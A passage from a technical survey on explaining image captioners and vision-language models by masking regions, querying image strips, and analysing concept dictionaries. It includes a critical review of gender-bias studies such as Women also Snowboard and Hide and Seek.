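EAGLE can also find regions that prevent a correct answer. In one example, InternVL3.5 failed to recognise a spoon partly covered by a fork, and hiding the head of the fork let it find the spoon. This may be more useful to someone checking a caption than a map of supporting evidence, because it suggests a specific change to the picture to test.

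#### Whether a greedy search finds the best regions

*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the theory behind this kind of search. For a given number of regions, greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value if the objective meets two conditions. Adding regions must never lower the objective, and the objective must have diminishing returns, meaning that a region never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. Earlier papers used this theory to motivate their searches.

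The guarantee doesn't apply to an objective like F. Showing only S is the same as hiding everything else, so the scores of a set and its complement always add up to the same number, which is 2 for one word. In the example, F is 1.2 for the dog and 0.8 for the sofa and background together. So if F has diminishing returns when regions join a set, it must have increasing returns when they join the complement. F can have both only if each region adds the same amount whatever else is visible, which is rarely true of a captioner.

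Gu and colleagues prove a different guarantee, but it requires further conditions, including that adding a region never lowers F. Those conditions may not hold for a real caption. The test results suggest that greedy search often works well in practice, but the first few regions it picks are not guaranteed to be the best small set.

They also made the search faster with a method called PhaseWin. For 64 regions, the original search evaluates F 2,080 times. Each evaluation runs the model on two altered images, one showing the regions and one hiding them, for a total of 4,160 runs. PhaseWin scans all remaining regions once, accepts the best, then rechecks only the most promising of the others before scanning again. The table shows the effect on 275 COCO images.

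| Model | Search | Runs of the model | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Greedy | 4,169 | 0.641 | 0.437 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | PhaseWin | 1,413 | 0.635 | 0.452 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Greedy | 2,932 | 0.628 | 0.435 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | PhaseWin | 1,402 | 0.616 | 0.447 |

PhaseWin loses little accuracy, but 1,400 runs is still a lot for one caption on a paid service. If the question is about three or four objects, hiding each one directly is cheaper.

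### Asking about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap* reduces the number of runs by asking the model about parts of the image instead of measuring changes in its caption. It cuts the photograph into horizontal strips and, separately, into vertical ones. It shows the model each strip alone and asks whether the thing in question, such as "a sofa", is present. From the logits of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the answer, it computes

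p = exp(z_yes) / [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)]

The score of each cell in the map is the value for its row multiplied by the value for its column. If the second row has a value of 0.9 and the third column 0.8, the cell where they cross gets 0.72. With eight rows and eight columns, 16 runs of the model are enough to score all 64 cells.

Multiplying rows by columns causes errors when two objects match the description. Suppose a photograph has a dog at the top left and another at the bottom right, and the map has three rows and three columns:

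| | Left (0.9) | Middle (0.1) | Right (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (0.9) | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Middle (0.1) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Bottom (0.9) | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

All four corners look equally important, although two of them contain no dog. The strips show which rows and columns contain a dog, but not which row goes with which column.

Using thinner strips doesn't reliably sharpen the map, because a very thin strip may not show enough of an object to recognise it. On 296 test images, *AnswerMap* compared the map's value at the place where the model itself pointed with the map's average. The value was 1.46 standard deviations above average with 6 strips in each direction, 1.14 with 8, and only 0.22 with 40. Combining a map of 3 strips in each direction with one of 5 reached 1.50 and takes 16 runs, the same number as 8 strips in each direction. The two maps' boundaries fall in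 different places, so together they divide each side of the image into seven parts while every strip stays fairly wide.

The method also ran on a closed model, GPT-6-sol, through its API. When the query was a truck with the number 14 on a snow bank, the 16-call map spread over two trucks in the same rows. Combining several grids, which took 58 calls, narrowed the map to the right truck. The paper shows only a few such examples for the closed model. Its larger tests used open models, and in those tests deleting the map's region often changed the answer.

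For captions, *AnswerMap* measures something somewhat different from the other methods. Its map for "sofa" shows where the model can recognise a sofa, and the model produces this map without the caption as input. If the captioner wrote "sofa" because of the dog, the map would still highlight the sofa. The method is therefore better suited to checking whether anything visible in the image supports a word than to explaining why the captioner wrote it. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, the highest value in the map separated correct claims from hallucinated ones with a score of 0.833, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

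### Access and remaining assumptions

All these methods count as black-box, but they need different things from a service.

| Method | What the service must return | Runs for one explanation | What the map explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cafagna and colleagues, with separate segmentation | Text | 2,048 for 11 regions | Changes in the caption's meaning |
| PixelSHAP | Text | Slightly more than the number of objects | Changes in the response's meaning |
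| *AnswerMap* | Probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word | 16 for an 8 by 8 map | Where the model recognises a named thing |
| EAGLE | Probabilities for a caption the user supplies | 4,160 for 64 regions | The probability of chosen words |

Many services that return probabilities give them only for the words the model generates, which isn't enough for EAGLE. If a service also lets the user write the start of the reply, the user can supply "a dog on a" and look for "sofa" among the most likely next words. This takes a separate call for each word, and "sofa" may drop off the list when the hidden region matters most. *AnswerMap* is easier to run because it needs only the first word of a short answer. If the service returned only text, without probabilities, each strip would give only a yes or no, and the map would no longer show gradations.

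None of these methods needs new code to read a new captioner's internals. But the user still has to choose the regions, and the comparison of segmentation models shows that this choice can change the result considerably even when the captioner stays the same.

How the regions are hidden can also affect the result. Half of the 2,048 combinations of 11 regions hide six or more, so many of the captions describe pictures unlike normal photographs. A captioner might mention a black shape or a torn picture, which would lower the similarity for reasons unrelated to the hidden objects. *AnswerMap* doesn't paint over anything, but a long thin strip is also an unusual photograph. Repeating part of the calculation with a second fill is as useful here as in a deletion test.

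Methods that use only text also depend on the embedding model. Suppose hiding the dog's head changes the caption to "a cat on a sofa". One embedding model may place this caption close to the original, because both describe a pet on furniture, while another may place them far apart. The head would get a low score with the first model and a high score with the second, although the captioner made the same mistake. In a long description, losing the only sentence about the dog may hardly change the embedding. None of the three studies that use embeddings reports how its maps would change with a different embedding model. A simple precaution is to read some of the new captions and check that the similarity scores match the differences a person would notice.

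## Going from one image to the model's general behaviour

Suppose a captioner writes "man" for a thousand photographs and we make a map for that word in each one. Averaging the maps pixel by pixel would mostly show where people stand in photographs, because the same pixel may belong to a face in one picture and a snowboard in the next. To learn how the captioner behaves in general, we need to convert each map into a measure we can compare across photographs, such as the fraction of the score that falls on the person. GroundingScore did this by replacing the top region with its label and averaging over a dataset.

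Another option is to automate the reading of the maps. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) did this for image classifiers in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*. Their pipeline blacks out everything outside the highlighted area, and a vision-language model rates how well the visible part supports the prediction. These ratings measure the map's plausibility, not its faithfulness. The pipeline then tabulates how often good and bad ratings go with right and wrong predictions. On 200 images, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.54, compared with 0.71 between people.

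### The person or the setting

Whether a captioner writes "man" because of the person or the setting is a question about its general behaviour. One way to answer it is as follows:

1. Collect photographs of men and women in similar settings, with outlines of the people and objects.
2. Fix the caption up to the word in question and explain the log-probability of "man" minus that of "woman".
3. Add up the scores on the person, on each kind of object and on the background.
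4. Average these totals over the photographs, keeping men and women separate.
5. Hide the person, and then the objects, to check the averages.

The second step matters because "man" and "woman" share most of their evidence. The table shows invented effects of hiding parts of a snowboarding photograph.

| Hidden region | Fall in log-probability of "man" | Fall in log-probability of "woman" | Difference |
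|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Snowboard | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.2 |

A map for "man" alone would rank the person first, because hiding the person removes the evidence that anyone is there. The difference shows that the snowboard influenced the choice between the two words more than the person did.

*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) tested captioners built on *Show and Tell*. These models are now of historical interest, but the study shows how to turn maps into a measurement. The researchers used 500 COCO photographs of men and 500 of women. For the word "man" or "woman" in a human-written caption, they made a Grad-CAM map and an occlusion map on a 10 by 10 grid. They scored both maps with the pointing game, using the outline of the person in the photograph instead of a box. The table gives the results for photographs of men.

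| | Grad-CAM (%) | Occlusion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 19.5 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary captioner | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Equalizer | 45.2 | 51.1 |

For the ordinary captioner, the highest point lay outside the man in about 60% of the photographs or more. Beating a random point is also easy, as in other pointing games. When the highest point missed the person, it fell more often on umbrellas, benches and suitcases for women, and on trucks, couches and pizzas for men. Both maps explained a single word rather than the difference between "man" and "woman", so even a hit may show only that the captioner had found a person.

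Burns and colleagues trained a captioner called Equalizer to correct the problem. During training they painted over the person and penalised any difference between the probabilities of "man" and "woman". A second penalty encouraged confident predictions when the person was visible. The share of women's photographs captioned with the wrong gender fell from 34.1% to 13.0%, while the share for men stayed between 4% and 5%. Part of the improvement came from using gendered words less often, as the share of men's photographs captioned without one rose from 20.7% to 36.4%.

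When the person in each test photograph was painted over, Equalizer still produced about twice as many male captions as female ones, and the ordinary captioner more than three times as many. The captioner may have inferred a man from the setting, or it may write "man" more often whatever the setting, because its training photographs showed about three men for every woman. Comparing settings would help separate these explanations, since a general tendency to write "man" should give a similar ratio for photographs with snowboards and those with umbrellas.

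Recent models make far fewer such errors on clear photographs. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested six models on 2,130 COCO photographs of single people. The error rates for men and women differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, compared with about 30 points for the ordinary 2018 captioner on a related set.

Xiang and colleagues warn against judging a model from one dataset, partly because the gender gap reversed for three of the six models on a second set of photographs. This is weak evidence, because for two of those three models the gap in each set amounted to only one or two photographs. The differences between tasks are more convincing. Phi-3.5-vision had almost no gap in captioning, but when it had to choose between "his" and "her" for people at work, its error rate was 13 percentage points higher for men than for women.

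### Hide and Seek

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, start from a named concept instead of a map. Their method uses SigLIP, a separate model that converts images and text into comparable vectors. For the concept "tie", it works as follows:

1. *Find.* Encode phrases such as "a photo of a tie" as a vector. Subtract the average vector of many unrelated words, and adjust the result so that it overlaps less with the other concepts under test. Then select the 50 photographs whose vectors are most similar to it.
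2. *Locate.* Compare the concept with each patch of a photograph. Keep the patches whose similarity is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is usually about 7% of them.
3. *Hide.* Cover those patches using seven different fills, including blur, black and noise. Keep the version whose change in image vector best matches the concept's vector.
4. *Measure.* Run the captioner on the original and the altered photograph and subtract the second score from the first.
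5. *Average.* Take the mean over the photographs, leaving out failed masks, and divide it by the standard deviation of the individual changes.

In symbols, the result for concept c is

Attr(c) = (1/K) Σᵢ [M(xᵢ) − M(x̃ᵢ)] / s_c

where K is the number of photographs, M the score, xᵢ a photograph, x̃ᵢ its altered copy and s_c the standard deviation. The method needs no weights and no photographs labelled with the concept, although the captioning test does require the probabilities of the words in each caption.

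#### The captioning experiment

The score in this test was the total probability of the male words in a caption minus that of the female words. Tokas and colleagues ran the test on ten captioners, ranging from the 2017 model of Anderson and colleagues to GPT-4o, with 79 kinds of object. The photographs came from a pool of 10,780 COCO images of people with objects. For each captioner, they listed the 20 objects with the highest positive scores as male-centric and the 20 with the most negative scores as female-centric. The table shows the objects that appeared on the most lists.

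| Male-centric object | Captioners | Female-centric object | Captioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 9 of 10 | Cake | 7 of 10 |
| Toaster | 8 of 10 | Hair dryer | 6 of 10 |
| Backpack | 7 of 10 | Teddy bear | 6 of 10 |
| Sandwich | 7 of 10 | Carrot | 6 of 10 |
| Bottle | 6 of 10 | Umbrella | 6 of 10 |

Some of this agreement could be luck. If each captioner ranked the objects at random, one or two of the 79 would still appear in at least six lists of each kind. Ties are very unlikely to appear in nine lists by chance, but the six lists for carrots are much less convincing evidence.

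The result for cake may also not apply to current captioners. The three models with the opposite result were LLaVA, BakLLaVA and GPT-4o, whose captions became less male when the cake was hidden. They are the only models in the test built on large language models.

A more basic problem is that an object can look male-centric just because it appears mostly in photographs of men. The photographs that best match "tie" probably show mostly men, so their captions start with high male scores. Suppose 45 of the 50 show men and 5 show women, and hiding *any* patch lowers the probability of the gendered word by 0.05. The average change is then (45 × 0.05 − 5 × 0.05) / 50 = 0.04, which makes ties look male-centric even though hiding them had no special effect. A deletion test that also hides random regions of the same size would reveal this, as would separate results for men and women, but the paper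 reports neither for captions.

The score also depends on how many gendered words a caption contains. Suppose the captioner writes "a man adjusting his tie", with a probability of 0.9 for "man" and 0.8 for "his", for a score of 1.7. If hiding the tie changes the caption to "a man standing", with a probability of 0.7 for "man", the score falls by 1.0. Losing "his" accounts for 0.8 of that fall, although the captioner still describes a man. The experiment also excluded captions without gendered words, so it may have missed cases where hiding an object changed "man" to "person".

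The paper says that earlier studies found similar trends. One of them, *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025), measured bias directly from the captions of 13 models. An appendix to *Hide and Seek* mentions correlations with independent bias measures, but the section it refers to doesn't give them.

#### Tests on classifiers

The numerical evidence for the method comes from image classifiers. Tokas and colleagues compared its scores with the effect of blacking out each concept, as outlined by people or a segmentation program. The rank correlations were 0.42 to 0.62 for three classifiers of faces, but only 0.26 to 0.34 for three classifiers of everyday scenes, which are closer to captioning. The best competing method reached 0.32 on faces and 0.21 on scenes.

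This comparison favours Hide and Seek because the reference scores also come from hiding things. To avoid that problem, the researchers ran a second test in which they marked a growing share of the training images with coloured blocks that revealed the answer. As a classifier came to rely on the blocks, the scores of real concepts should have fallen. The correlation between the two was 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on scenes. TCAV, an older method that measures how sensitive a classifier's output is to a direction in its internal vectors, had correlations of 0.27 and −0.42.

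### Concept dictionaries

Someone who has the captioner's weights can look for concepts without naming them first. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, build a small dictionary of concepts for one word at a time. For "dog", they collected 3,693 photographs for which both the captioner and a person had written "dog". From each photograph they took the captioner's internal vector for that word, near the end of the language model, and put the vectors side by side in a table Z. They then approximated the table as a product:

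Z ≈ U × V

Each of the 20 columns of U is a concept, and V records how strongly each photograph activates it. The activations can't be negative, and a penalty keeps most of them close to zero. Cafagna and colleagues used a similar factorisation to find regions within one image, but here each column of Z comes from a different photograph.

Researchers can interpret a concept by looking at the photographs that activate it most and by using the model's output layer to convert it into words. The concepts for "dog" included hot dogs, black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies, running, herds, and cats together with dogs. In LLaVA, each visual token keeps its place in the image, so researchers can also compare a concept with the visual tokens to make a map.

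Some concepts matched their labels much better than others. Parekh and colleagues labelled about 160 test photographs and, for each of four concepts, checked the ones that strongly activated it. All the photographs for "hot dog" fitted the label, as did 93% for "black dog" and 76% for "brown dog". Only half fitted "bulldog", and that concept also responded to toy dogs.

A dictionary describes what the model represents, which may differ from what determines its words. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, for example, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four models pictures of workers whose gender was hidden. For babysitters, the models' internal vectors often leaned towards female words, but when the models had to guess the gender, they answered "male" for 72% to 97% of the pictures. When asked simply to describe what the person was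 doing, three of the four almost always used neutral wording.

Newer work often replaces the small dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few features from a set of thousands. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses one to separate visual, textual and shared concepts. Others change the features and observe the output:

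- *SAE++* (2026) learns groups of related features from 20,000 COCO images in the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B. It then sets a group to plus or minus three times its typical strength while the model writes a caption.
- *CFM* (2026) switches off named concepts, such as those related to pizza, and compares the captions before and after. Its success rate varied greatly between categories.
- An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, switched off features tied to gender in InternVL2. Differences between its answers about men and women fell by 40% to 50%, although this test used questions, not captions.

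Such interventions are better evidence than a list of concepts because they show that a feature can affect the caption. But like a grey rectangle, a feature at three times its normal strength may put the model in a state that no photograph produces.

### Missing concepts and cancelled effects

Hide and Seek tests only the concepts on its list of 79 COCO objects, which doesn't include snow, long hair or a kitchen as a whole. It can't test lighting or mood because there is no region to hide. A dictionary can reveal patterns nobody expected, but one with 20 concepts may leave almost half of the squared variation in the vectors unexplained. The dictionary of Parekh and colleagues also leaves out photographs where the captioner wrote "dog" and the person didn't, so it isn't suited to explaining hallucinated dogs.

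Both approaches have difficulty separating things that occur together. A mask over a tie may also cover a collar and part of a suit. Separating the vectors for "tie" and "suit" helps to choose the patches, but it doesn't separate the objects in the photograph. One concept in a dictionary can stand for a combination, such as a cat with a dog. Photographs of ties without suits, and of suits without ties, would better distinguish the effect of the tie from that of the suit.

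Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Suppose hiding an umbrella lowers the male score by 0.3 in beach photographs and raises it by 0.3 in street photographs, while hiding a bottle hardly changes it anywhere.

| Object | 25 beach photographs | 25 street photographs | Average change | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Bottle | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

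Both objects have an average of zero, but the umbrella affects every caption. If the search had found 40 beach photographs and 10 street photographs, the umbrella would have an average of 0.18 and look male-centric, even though the captioner was the same.

Dividing by the standard deviation can add to the problem, because small, consistent changes can then score higher than large, variable ones. An object with an average change of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 2, while one with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 1. The average size of the changes is therefore worth reporting too, along with the same figure for random masks, since noise alone makes this average greater than zero.

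In another part of their study, Tokas and colleagues explain a model that finds crop fields in satellite images. Recognising the danger of pooling, they repeated the analysis separately for 14 countries and found mostly consistent results. The corresponding step for a captioner would be to split the photographs by setting and by whether they show men or women.
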